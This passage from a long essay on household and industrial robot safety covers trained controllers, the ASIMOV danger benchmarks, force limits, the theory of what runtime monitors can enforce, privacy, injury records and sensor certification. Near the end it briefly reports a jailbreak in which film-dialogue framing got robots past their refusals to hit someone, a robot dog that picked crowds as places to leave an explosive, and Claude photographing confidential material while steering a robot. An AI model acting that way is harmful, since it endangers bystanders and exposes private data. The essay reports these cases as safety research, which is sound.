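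The best argument for training is that a controller can avoid trouble long before a filter would act. The barrier filter described earlier does not act on a robot moving at 1 m/s until it is half a metre from the wall. A trained controller can choose a wider doorway several metres back, or move the wine glasses aside before reaching behind them. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies this idea by training the controller on the future safety costs that a video world model predicts for candidate actions. Training can also avoid a problem Nakamura and colleagues encountered, in which the filter pushed the arm into situations its controller had never learned to handle.

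However, the behaviour depends on the model's training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room homes without the special hazards, its cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate dropped to 64.5%. Changing only the colours in the test homes raised the cost of the hardest task from about 8 to 15. They also ran the trained controller on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking things up. They published videos of this but no failure counts.

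### What an average allows

A limit on average cost is much weaker than a limit on every action. Suppose the limit is an average of one unsafe event per run. A controller can meet it with one event in every run, or with none in 99 runs and a hundred in the next. A barrier filter instead requires *h* to stay above zero at every moment of every run, so earlier safe runs can't offset a later violation.

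A tight enough budget restricts rare failures. If every unsafe event adds at least 1 to a run's cost and later steps count in full, the share of runs with any such event can't exceed the average cost. An average of 0.001 would mean an unsafe event in at most one run in a thousand. SafeVLA's budget for finding an object was about 2.3, which permits an unsafe event in every run. The average also holds only for homes like those where it was measured. And unless the designer weights events differently, brushing a door frame may count the same as touching exposed wiring.

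*VLSA* (2025) also objects, as Kim and colleagues do, that safety training has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot runs.

Better training can reduce the number of failures. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on average safety cost tend to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Like the latent filters, its method learns an estimate of the safe set from camera images, but it uses the estimate during training. The controller learns to pursue the task where the robot is safe and to recover near the edge of the safe set. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The improvement is large, but safety still depends entirely on the controller.

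### Testing what models know about danger

A controller can hardly avoid a danger that it doesn't recognise. Google DeepMind, which gave its AutoRT robots a written constitution, has built a series of tests named after Isaac Asimov to measure how well models recognise danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first test, in which a model receives a situation and an instruction and judges whether the instruction is desirable. The researchers compare its answers with people's and check whether a constitution brings the two closer.

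Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. They used AI models to turn injury reports from American emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. They also included 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. The model being tested had to point to objects that the robot could handle within the rule.

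The best models of September 2025 named the likely injury in a written scenario 92% of the time, but correctly judged whether a proposed action would make things safer only 74% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text. In the image test, even the best model broke the rule 38.6% of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern matters for robots because they have to work from cameras and choose actions. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models, the kind that fit on a robot, generally did worse.

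Timing was another weakness. When asked to identify the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury in each video, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 75 cm in that time.

Some of this was easy to improve. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 more images with rules, after which it broke the rules less often than any other model they tested. They gave it worked examples that listed each object and whether it satisfied the rule, then penalised it for pointing at a forbidden one. The model learned to point at the right objects, but moving an arm safely among them requires more than that.

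The newest test in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers supervision. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in July 2026 for models that plan a task and hand the movements to a vision-language-action model. The planning model must refuse tasks that break the robot's operating rules, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, keep the movement model from attempting tasks it is unlikely to complete, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear (Google DeepMind, *Evals*).

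Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's current planning model beats its predecessor and other companies' leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also halted a humanoid robot when somebody approached and resumed only when the area was clear. These are Google's own results, and Google doesn't treat them as a substitute for other protection. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids use in safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says an earlier version's ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

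### Looking inside the model

Benchmarks and safety training both judge a controller by its behaviour. A model can do well in every test and still have learned something that goes wrong in a real house. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit founded in 2026, is most concerned about this kind of failure. In its white paper, *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the institute says it expects companies to fix ordinary clumsiness themselves, since nobody will buy a robot that fails one time in five. It calls for more researchers to work on interpreting, aligning and controlling the large models that now run robots.

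The institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building such models and humanoids, and says that funding dedicated to their safety "rounds to zero". It argues that existing work on robot and chatbot safety does not make up for this. Traditional robot safety deals mostly with narrow tasks where harm is easy to define. Safety work on chatbots may not carry over, because developers retrain the models to produce movements and sometimes attach a separate network to generate them. The paper cites an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot model, photographed confidential material for a user while steering a robot, although it would refuse to reveal secrets in text.

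The funding comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. It compares all the money these companies have raised with only the money that funders have earmarked for safety, which leaves out most of the safety work at Google DeepMind and in university groups. The institute making the comparison is also asking for donations. Its narrower claim about interpretation is stronger, since SafeVLA and the ASIMOV tests don't explain why a model moved as it did.

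The institute's founders published an early study of the internal workings of vision-language-action models in 2025. They found that concepts from the original language model survive the robot training and help determine the robot's movements. One of the institute's proposed research challenges is to find the internal signals that track fragile objects or nearby people. If researchers could do that reliably, a monitor might detect, before the robot moved, that the controller had missed a child. This would provide some of the separate checking that a trained controller lacks. Such a monitor is a long way off, and the institute warns that many of the techniques may not work on the networks that now generate movements in some of these models.

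### A body too weak to do much harm

A weak body doesn't depend on perception to be safe. At 1 m/s, an arm with 5 kg of moving mass carries 2.5 J of kinetic energy, and one with 50 kg carries 25 J. At that speed, the lighter arm brings only 2.5 J to a collision even if the camera is dirty, the controller misclassifies a person as an object, or someone has hacked the software to ignore people. It can also work right beside someone, where a separation monitor would stop it.

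Energy alone doesn't determine the danger, because the motors can keep pushing after contact. Factories therefore use power and force limiting, for which ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum force for each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 N if the robot pins the person against something and 280 N for a brief bump.

To turn the bump limit into a speed, the specification treats the chest as a spring of stiffness *k* = 25,000 N/m with 40 kg behind it. The peak force is

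*F* = *v*√(*μk*), where *μ* = *m*R*m*H/(*m*R + *m*H)

*m*R is the robot's moving mass and *m*H is the person's. With 5 kg of moving mass, *μ* is 4.4 kg and the force of a bump at 1 m/s peaks at 333 N, so the arm has to slow to 0.84 m/s to stay under 280 N. With 50 kg, the force at 1 m/s peaks at 745 N, and the arm has to slow to 0.38 m/s to stay under the same limit.

Padding also reduces the peak force. If it is as stiff as the chest, it halves the combined stiffness and divides the peak force by √2. The light arm's bump then peaks at 236 N, so the arm may move at 1 m/s after all. Compliant joints, which give way when pushed, have a similar effect. So does a motor with little gearing, because a gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio. At 100:1, the rotor's inertia is effectively 10,000 times larger.

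1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, bases much of its safety case on this kind of design. Its launch material of October 2025 describes a robot of about 30 kg, roughly half the weight of many full-size humanoids, with a soft polymer body and motors that pull on tendons so that the limbs move gently and with little energy. 1X also advertises that NEO can lift about 70 kg, which takes nearly 700 N. Half that force, from one arm, is more than twice the limit for a pinned chest. NEO's low weight makes its bumps milder, but something still has to control how hard it pushes. It could do without that control only if its motors were too weak to produce the force, and then it couldn't lift the load. If a separate circuit caps the motor current, that circuit is a virtual cage.

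The force limits also have gaps. They come from studies of adults, and the specification permits no bumps to the head or face, so the designer has to keep the arm away from people's heads. In a home, a toddler's head may be level with the drawer the robot is opening. A falling humanoid also brings down far more mass than an arm.

Other harms barely depend on the robot's strength. Even a weak arm can tip a bottle of acid over somebody. A 10 kg child who slips from its grip a metre above the floor lands with 98 J of energy from gravity alone, and a cap on grip force makes that accident more likely if the child wriggles. If the arm holds a knife with a tip of one square millimetre, a push of 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm², more than the specification allows anywhere on the body. 1X has said that NEO won't handle anything hot, heavy or sharp. This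 rule is sensible, but the robot's soft body can't enforce it, because enforcing it requires recognising, for example, that a pan is hot.

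## Which harms can be written as a boundary

1X could enforce its rule against hot objects with an infrared thermometer in each of NEO's palms and a few lines of code that keep the hand from closing on anything above 50 °C. It would have more trouble with sharp objects, because no comparable instrument measures sharpness, and better brakes or a faster computer wouldn't help with that. Real sensors do fail, and stopping can itself be dangerous, but the cage wouldn't prevent some harms even if every sensor were exact and the robot always had a safe action to fall back on.

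### Two pours that look the same

Barez points out that when a robot pours boiling water from a kettle, the tilt, flow and path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Suppose the monitor measures the arm's joint angles and speeds and the kettle's tilt. If the robot fills a mug one day and repeats the same movements the next, when a child has pushed the mug aside and put her hand in its place, the readings are identical. Any limit on those readings that would protect the child's hand would also stop the robot from filling the mug.

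To put this generally, let *x* be the complete state of the room and *m*(*x*) the part of it that the monitor measures. A boundary is then a rule *D* that takes all the measurements so far and returns "permit" or "forbid". Take a harmful run *x* and an intended run *x*′ for which

*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) at every moment up to *T*

where *T* is the last moment at which overriding the controller would still prevent the harm. *D* gets the same inputs in both runs, so it must return the same answer. This is true of a speed cap and a barrier function, and it is equally true of a neural network. The cut-off at *T* matters because most harms show up in some measurement eventually. A microphone would pick up the child's scream, but by then the water has landed.

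The argument applies to one set of measurements, and the designer can choose a different set. If the monitor also tracks hands, it can forbid tilting the kettle while any part of a hand is in the column of air below the spout, which distinguishes the two pours. The new rule also stops the robot from filling a mug that somebody is holding out with a finger over the rim, which most people would accept. They might not accept that it also stops the robot from rinsing somebody's hands under warm water, so the designer adds a thermometer and applies the rule only above 40 °C. The result is still only a few lines of code, and an engineer can test each one.

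A designer who can't separate the two pours can still make the bad one less harmful. The monitor could limit the kettle to 60 °C or to a single cupful, though the tea would be slightly worse. Many real limits on speed and force work this way. They make a collision milder, even though they apply equally to a handshake.

Barak Or (2026) likewise explains in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review, that a safety filter works only if the action, the state and the constraints are in a form it can evaluate.

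### The robot that never brings the medicine

Some harms consist of the robot failing to act. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a system and halt it. He was writing about computer security, where firewalls and the cores of operating systems work this way, but his result doesn't depend on the kind of system.

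Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. First, the monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other runs that might have happened. Second, a violation must be permanent, because the monitor can't wait to see whether later steps undo it. Third, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they have the form "this never happens". One of Schneider's examples is that a program never sends a message after it has read a file. For a robot, a safety property could be "the gripper never crosses this plane".

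A rule of the form "this eventually happens" is a liveness property. Suppose a care robot must eventually bring a patient her tablets. If she doesn't have them at nine o'clock, or even by midnight, the robot hasn't broken the rule, because it may still bring them. The monitor can therefore never establish a violation. Halting the robot wouldn't help either, because it would stop the tablets from arriving.

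Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except serve that customer, but the seller can still stop working. Similarly, a monitor could block every errand except fetching the tablets, and the robot could still stand in the corridor all day without breaking any limit.

Stricter limits don't prevent the harm a robot causes by failing to act. Schneider notes that ruling out more behaviour never breaks a safety property, and that in the extreme case a monitor could rule out everything. A robot that is switched off complies with every speed limit and forbidden zone. Stopping a welding arm reduces a factory's output, but stopping a care robot could be fatal to a patient with a heart condition. A care home that judged its robots by how seldom they crossed a boundary would give an idle robot top marks.

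### Deadlines, and monitors that can act

A rule that the tablets must arrive by 8:10 is a safety property, because there is a definite moment at which the robot breaks it. Schneider pointed out that a halting monitor still can't enforce a deadline like this, because time keeps passing after the system is halted.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), David Basin, Jugé and colleagues divide events into those that the monitor can control and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an event it controls. It can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, because it controls the login. It can't enforce a rule that every request must be met within three time units, because the violation happens at a tick, which it can only observe. Similarly, a monitor on the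 care robot can prevent an overdose by blocking the dispenser for four hours after each dose, but it can't prevent a missed dose.

Many physical events, like the ticks of a clock, are outside a monitor's control. Once a glass has left the gripper, for example, the monitor can't stop it from falling. For collisions, designers use a safe set, which moves the boundary back to the last command that could still make a difference. This doesn't work when the harm is a robot's failure to bring a patient's tablets, because forbidding commands can't make the robot deliver them.

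Most robot monitors can do more than halt. In a machine that has to respond in every control cycle, such as a walking robot, the monitor often can't halt or delay anything. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) covers such systems, where the monitor has to edit a bad command immediately. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor act between cycles as well. In its example, a faulty cruise control must stay more than 10 m behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. It starts 95 m behind, and the monitor's model allows acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 m. The controller commands acceleration after 1 second, and the monitor delays the command to 1.29 seconds, when the gap is large enough. At 5.22 seconds the gap drops below 100 m again. No command is due from the controller, so the monitor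 inserts one to hold the speed. It suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserts a deceleration at 10.67 seconds. Without the monitor, the gap would have fallen below 10 m. This monitor can do more than Schneider's, but the rules it enforces are still of the "never" kind.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor that can suppress and insert actions can also enforce some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program that takes any action must eventually record an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions, lets the program continue as if they had taken effect, and releases them once the audit appears. If the audit never appears, the monitor never releases them.

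A robot can rarely use this method. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't hold back an action that needs an outside system to carry it out, such as sending an email and waiting for the reply. Nearly all of a robot's actions are of this kind. For example, it can't pour water provisionally.

The remaining case is inserting actions, which is possible only for actions the monitor can carry out by itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on European data-protection law, classifies events by whether the monitor can observe, suppress or cause them. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* and later in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues built monitors that can issue commands at any time, without waiting for the system to act first. Such a monitor could phone a nurse at 8:10 if the dispenser was still full, using only a clock,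 a sensor and a phone line. To deliver the tablets itself, it would have to pick up the right box, find the patient and check that she was awake, which would require most of the skills of the learned controller it was supposed to supervise.

### When touching people is the job

A rule that keeps the robot away from people forbids dressing, lifting, massage and haircuts, so these tasks need limits on how the robot touches someone. Lifting a 70 kg patient takes about 690 N, far more than the factory limit for force on a pinned chest. A single force cap therefore cannot allow the lift and also prevent a crushed rib.

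When a robot lifts a person, pressure distinguishes a safe hold from a harmful one better than force does. If each arm carries half the person's weight on 300 cm² of padding, the pressure is about 1.1 N/cm². If one arm slips and its half rests on 10 cm² of rib, the pressure there is 34 N/cm². A robot with pressure-sensitive skin could enforce a limit between these figures, but it would have to respond without letting go.

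Harm is harder to write as a boundary when a robot dresses someone. A robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm with 15 N may be freeing the cloth from a button or bending a thumb backwards inside the sleeve, and the gripper's force and position can be the same in both cases. The simplest remedy is to give the person a switch that stops the robot, which adds a measurement that distinguishes the two cases. This works for people who can feel the thumb and press the switch, but some patients can't do either after a stroke.

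In massage, the same push may be pleasant on a muscle and harmful on a cracked rib. Someone who knows about the rib can draw the boundary beforehand, as the surgical team does for a knee replacement with Mako. A barber's robot could likewise keep its scissors a fixed distance from the ears, which have a definite shape and position. A boundary can therefore work for robots that touch people, but someone usually has to fit it to the particular body. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025), expect the risk of injury to rise as robots take on housework, surgery and nursing care, and they found much room for research that assumes physical contact with people.

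### What the robot carries, and what it leaves behind

A limit on the gripper may not cover what it is holding. Suppose a robot turns on the spot at 1 radian (57 degrees) per second, with its gripper half a metre from its axis. The gripper moves at a gentle 0.5 m/s. If it is holding a plank that extends another two metres outward, the far end moves at 2.5 m/s. This is easy to fix, because the plank's length can be measured and the monitor can treat the plank as part of the arm.

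A litre of drain cleaner and a litre of lemonade can weigh the same and move in the same way, so limits on weight and motion can't stop a robot from pouring drain cleaner into a glass while still letting it pour lemonade. In a warehouse, the owner can put a machine-readable label on every hazardous container and have the monitor check it. Labels are less reliable in a home, where somebody may have poured the drain cleaner into an old lemonade bottle.

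Some harm comes long after the robot has finished. When a robot opens a gas tap to make soup, the movement is the same whether or not it later closes the tap. The harm comes from failing to close it, which is an omission, like the tablets. The rule "every tap that the robot opens, it eventually closes" resembles an example from Ligatti and colleagues, in which a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Their method can enforce this for one resource but not for two or more, because the program can always keep one open while it closes another, so the monitor never reaches a point where everything is closed.

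In a kitchen, though, an electric valve that shuts off the gas after 30 minutes, or as soon as the flame goes out, would prevent most of the harm without the theorem or any information about the robot. This replaces "eventually" with a deadline, which a simple device can enforce on its own by closing the valve. Because the boundary is now in the stove, it also protects people who cook for themselves.

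Limits on a robot's behaviour can catch only some badly fitted parts. If a robot tightens the bolts on a car's brakes, for example, a monitor can catch loose bolts by requiring a final torque between 100 and 110 N·m. A cross-threaded bolt can reach that torque without being properly seated, but it usually does so after too few turns, so a monitor that also measures the angle of rotation can catch it. A bolt made of the wrong steel may pass both tests and snap a year later, because the fault doesn't affect how the robot moves. The factory has to inspect its supplies to find such faults.

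### Cameras and hostile users

A home robot needs its camera to avoid tripping over the cat, but the same camera also records the letters on the table. The robot can therefore breach privacy while moving normally. Keeping it out of the bathroom helps, but it can still record private things in the living room.

Schneider's conditions explain why this is hard even for a monitor that can read every message the robot sends. Suppose a cleaning robot tells its manufacturer only what time it finished. If it takes longer whenever somebody is at home, a few weeks of these messages reveal when the house is empty. No single message reveals this. Detecting the leak requires comparing what the robot sent with what it would have sent from an empty house, but a monitor observes only the run that took place. Schneider concludes that no monitor of his kind can enforce a policy that forbids exactly this leak.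 It can enforce a stricter policy, such as cutting the network connection whenever the camera is on, which prevents the leak but also blocks video calls to the doctor.

Narrower privacy rules are more practical. If the robot's software must request permission each time it uses personal data, a monitor can deny the request. If the software has a command for deleting a recording, a monitor can issue that command. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* describes both arrangements. These arrangements cover only the uses that go through the monitor, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways of sending a message, some deep inside it.

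Users who want to cause harm are harder still to stop, because they can look for a plan that stays inside the limits. In tests by Barez and colleagues, robots refused a plain order to hit somebody, but the safeguards failed when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as good places to leave an explosive. A geofence could keep the dog out of a stadium however the request was worded. But limits on weight, location and speed can't distinguish a bomb from a stack of books that weighs the same and travels along the same pavement at the same speed.

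Suppose a man tells a household robot to stand in the bedroom doorway so that his wife can't leave. The robot is stationary, exerts no force on anybody and is in a permitted room, so it could trap her for hours without coming near any of its limits. An emergency button that makes the robot move aside would help her, as long as the designer thought to include one and the man hasn't taped over it.

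### How far more measurements help

Engineers who favour virtual cages can reply that monitors should measure more, and in many cases they are right. With a thermometer and a hand tracker, both of which exist, a monitor could detect boiling water being poured on a hand. Temperature, pressure and hand position each distinguish some harmful acts from the intended ones. Because these are physical quantities, an engineer can test the instrument against a known value, state its largest error and move the boundary back by that amount.

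The tracked hand is a borderline case because the software that finds hands in camera images is usually a trained network whose errors nobody can firmly bound. But its output is a position, which an engineer can check with a ruler, and in a workshop a glove with markers or a light curtain can replace the network.

Other distinctions are judgements that no instrument measures, such as whether a patient is wincing or laughing, whether a bottle holds bleach, or whether a woman in a doorway wants to get past. A monitor can make them only with a model that has learned from examples, as the semantic filters do. The monitor is then a second learned component, and the engineer again has to ask how it will behave in a room it wasn't trained on.

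A learned monitor can still be useful, because judging an action is often easier than choosing one, and the monitor can be set to err on the side of caution. But when harm is rare, a cautious monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose a robot does 200 things a day that the monitor has to judge, one in 10,000 of them would hurt somebody, and the monitor is right 99% of the time. It would face a dangerous action about once every 50 days and miss one roughly every 14 years, which is good. It would also stop the robot unnecessarily twice a day, making about a hundred false stops for every justified one. The owner might well switch the monitor off, as pilots do with equipment that interrupts them.

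Adding measurements also multiplies the number of rules. Ten yes-or-no facts about a kitchen, such as whether the water is hot and whether a child is present, can combine in 1,024 ways. Most combinations don't need a separate rule, but somebody has to work out which ones do.

It is often cheaper to change the task so that a simple measurement is enough. A drinks machine can keep its hot water off until somebody closes a door in front of the cup, which makes it very hard to scald a hand and requires only a switch on the door. A care home could keep its medicines in a dispenser that releases one dose at a time. Factories routinely change tasks in this way because they control what enters the robot's cell. This is harder in a home, where a robot has to handle whatever mugs and bottles the family owns.

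### What injury records can tell

How much this matters depends on how often each kind of harm occurs. The best evidence would be a catalogue of real robot injuries and near misses, with a judgement on whether a boundary stated in advance would have stopped each one. No such catalogue appears to exist, though someone could start one from existing records.

The largest set of injury records covers Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, mostly from manufacturing, and sorted them by the event that caused the injury.

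| Event | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects and equipment | 623 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 222 | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Harmful substances or environments | 93 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 24 | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Limits on a robot's motion could have prevented some of the contact injuries, but probably few of the others. Overexertion, for example, includes back strain from lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine. The contact figure overestimates what a cage could prevent, because it includes 165 cases in which workers struck themselves against something. The robot had no power in at least 202 of all the claims. The cost figures also need care, because six cases of permanent total disability account for about half of the total cost, and falls by five construction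 workers account for more than half of the cost of falls.

Caged robots injured workers in 150 of the claims, and uncaged robots in 336. The descriptions of the other 590, which are one to three sentences long, don't record whether the robot was caged. We can't tell from these counts whether cages helped, because we don't know how many robots of each kind there were. Claims fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may be part of the reason. That is plausible, but the count of claims isn't adjusted for changes in the number of robots or the hours people spent near them.

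Boundaries seem more useful for preventing more serious accidents. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe accidents that American employers reported between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the most common injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs and fingers. A boundary could plausibly have prevented many of those amputations, but only if the monitor measured where fingers were and not just whether somebody was nearby.

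Many of the workers whose deaths Larry Layne counted were doing maintenance. In an early case listed on the *Robotics* page of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. A rule that the arm may not move while anybody is within its range would have saved him. But the rule would also forbid technicians to watch the moving arm up close to find a fault, which is sometimes part of their job. The two situations differ in the arm's speed, so a slow maintenance mode can allow the inspection and prevent most of the harm in cases like the worker's.

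Anyone compiling the catalogue would have to read the cases one by one. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in 2024, but also one who died of natural causes in 2023. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* points to fuller investigations of individual deaths. For each case, the compiler would need to find out which measurement first departed from normal work, and whether there was still time to act. They would also have to apply the proposed boundary to ordinary shifts, to check that it would prevent the accident without forbidding the job.

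None of these sources include near misses, because a worker who isn't hurt has nothing to claim for. From 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require safety logs, which should show when a monitor intervened. These logs could fill part of the gap if manufacturers shared them.

All of these records also come from workplaces, mostly factories, where engineers had already chosen tasks that suit a fenced area. They describe hardly any scalded children or medication errors because hardly any of those robots poured tea or handed out medicine. The emergency-department reports behind the ASIMOV-2.0 tests describe accidents closer to home life, and a researcher could ask whether a limit on a robot in the person's place would have prevented each one. The answers would be hypothetical, but household robots haven't been in enough homes for long enough to provide real accident data.

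## Whether the boundary can be sensed and protected

Even when a harm can be written as a boundary, the monitor can only compare that boundary with its sensor readings. If the sensors place a robot 5 cm farther from a wall than it is, a monitor that allows only the exact stopping distance will brake too late, and the robot will hit the wall. The theorems behind safety filters allow for such errors if the designer knows their maximum size and widens the margin to match.

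A position error adds its own length to the margin. A delay adds the distance the robot covers during it, so at 1 m/s another 0.1 s adds 0.1 m. An error in the model of the robot, such as overestimating its brakes, lengthens the braking distance. The table starts from the robot in the stopping-distance example, which brakes at 2 m/s² after a 0.1 s delay, and adds a position error of 3 cm, another 0.1 s of delay and a 20% loss of braking.

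| Speed | Planned stopping distance | Position error | Extra delay | Weaker brakes | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.11 m | 0.03 m | 0.05 m | 0.02 m | 0.21 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.54 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.68 m |

Slowing the robot down reduces the margin needed for delay and weak brakes, but not the margin needed for position error. The designer also has to plan for the largest possible error, which may be much larger than the typical one. A camera that is usually accurate to within a centimetre but is occasionally off by half a metre needs either a half-metre margin or a way to detect the bad readings.

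### The robot's position and the person's

A robot arm can measure its own position precisely. Each joint has an encoder, a sensor that reads the joint's angle, and an error of 0.01 degrees in one joint moves a gripper one metre away by less than 0.2 mm. The encoder works in the dark and in smoke, doesn't have to recognise anything, and can be checked by a second encoder on the same joint. An arm bolted to the floor therefore needs only small margins for measurement error in its limits on joint angles, tool position and speed. A mobile robot is harder to locate because its wheels slip.

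People don't have encoders, so their position is harder to measure than a robot arm's. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the space the arm may occupy before it stops is tightly known, but the space a person may occupy is not. The certifiable methods in use today assume that any part of the body could move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. Under that assumption, if the robot needs half a second to stop, a hand could be anywhere within a metre of its last position on camera.

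Their method replaces this assumption with a learned prediction and a measured allowance for its errors. Two cameras locate the person's joints, and a network predicts where each joint will be over the next moments and how uncertain each prediction is. The researchers then test the network on recorded movements it was not trained on and divide each error by the uncertainty the network gave. They pick a value larger than all but a tiny, chosen fraction of the results. During operation, the system multiplies each new uncertainty by that value to get the radius of a sphere around the predicted joint. The robot may move only if it can stop without touching any sphere. The spheres took up 7.6 times less volume than the worst-case assumption requires. The guarantee holds only if people near the robot move like those in the recordings.

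### The reliability that factories demand

Factory safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail. ISO 13849-1 grades these functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e, the highest. Thumm and colleagues note that applications in which people and robots work together commonly aim for PL d, which permits between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in 1 million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job, but it injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year at PL d would have between 2 and 20 such failures a year.

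According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the level depends on the system's redundancy, the average time before each channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and the system's resistance to faults that disable several channels at once. This approach works well for relays and processors because their manufacturers can measure how often they break.

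A network that misses a crouching worker is still running exactly as it did when it was installed, so a self-test finds no fault, and a second copy of the network would miss the worker too. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, add that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, such as what counts as a human. Engineers then have nothing exact to test the network against, and the training data have to serve as the specification. The team was developing a detector that stops a robot arm for people but not for passing driverless carts, and could not derive definite requirements for the network's performance at the outset. They report that the most promising standard for the purpose, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still unfinished.

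To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, an engineer needs about 3 million hours without one. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, and the count arguably starts again whenever the developer retrains the network.

Thumm and colleagues came close to PL d with a shorter method, which estimates the rate of dangerous failures from a limited set of recorded movements. They put the rate below 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour with 99.999% confidence, just inside the limit, but say that meeting the limit is necessary, not sufficient, for PL d. The figure assumes that a person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If somebody worked there for the whole hour and failures rose in proportion, the rate would be 26 times higher and well outside PL d. The method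 also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, and they leave the case of people walking in and out for later work.

Sensors that only measure whether something is there have reached the required levels sooner. According to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, the Norwegian company Sonair announced in June that its ultrasonic sensor had been certified to PL d. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026) reports that a depth camera from the German manufacturer Sick has reached PL c, one level lower. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a certified AI camera that uses learned detection to stop a machine when a person enters a critical zone. The camera is certified to SIL 1, a level on a parallel scale that allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures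 as PL d.

A sensor that treats everything as a possible person doesn't need to distinguish people from objects, but the robot also stops for carts, boxes and swinging doors.

### One false stop in 10,000 checks

Even a monitor that wrongly detects a person in only one of every 10,000 checks will stop the robot unnecessarily about every 17 minutes if it checks ten times a second. That is about 29 false stops in an eight-hour shift, and if each lasts half a minute, the robot loses about a quarter of an hour. To reduce this to one false stop a shift, the error rate would have to fall to one in 288,000 checks.

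The usual remedy for false detections is to stop only after two detections in a row. If false detections were independent, this would cut them to one in 100 million checks, or about one every four months of continuous running. But the second check takes another 0.1 s, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.1 m closer to the person, and the gap shrinks further if the person is walking towards it. Requiring two detections also makes misses more likely, because a monitor that detects a real person in 99% of single checks will detect them twice in a row only 98% of the time.

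Errors in successive images are rarely independent. A reflection on a wet floor can look like a leg for several seconds, and a worker in dark overalls against a dark machine can go undetected for just as long. An isolated miss matters little because the next check comes a tenth of a second later, but a run of misses is dangerous. Multiplying the error rates of single images badly underestimates how often such runs occur.

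Thumm and colleagues reduced unnecessary stops in another way. When an image looks unlike the training data, their system lets the robot continue for a while using the last accepted prediction of where the person could be. This cut interruptions by 24% in their real-world tests. The prediction covers only a short period, so the robot still has to stop if good images don't return.

### Verdicts that go out of date

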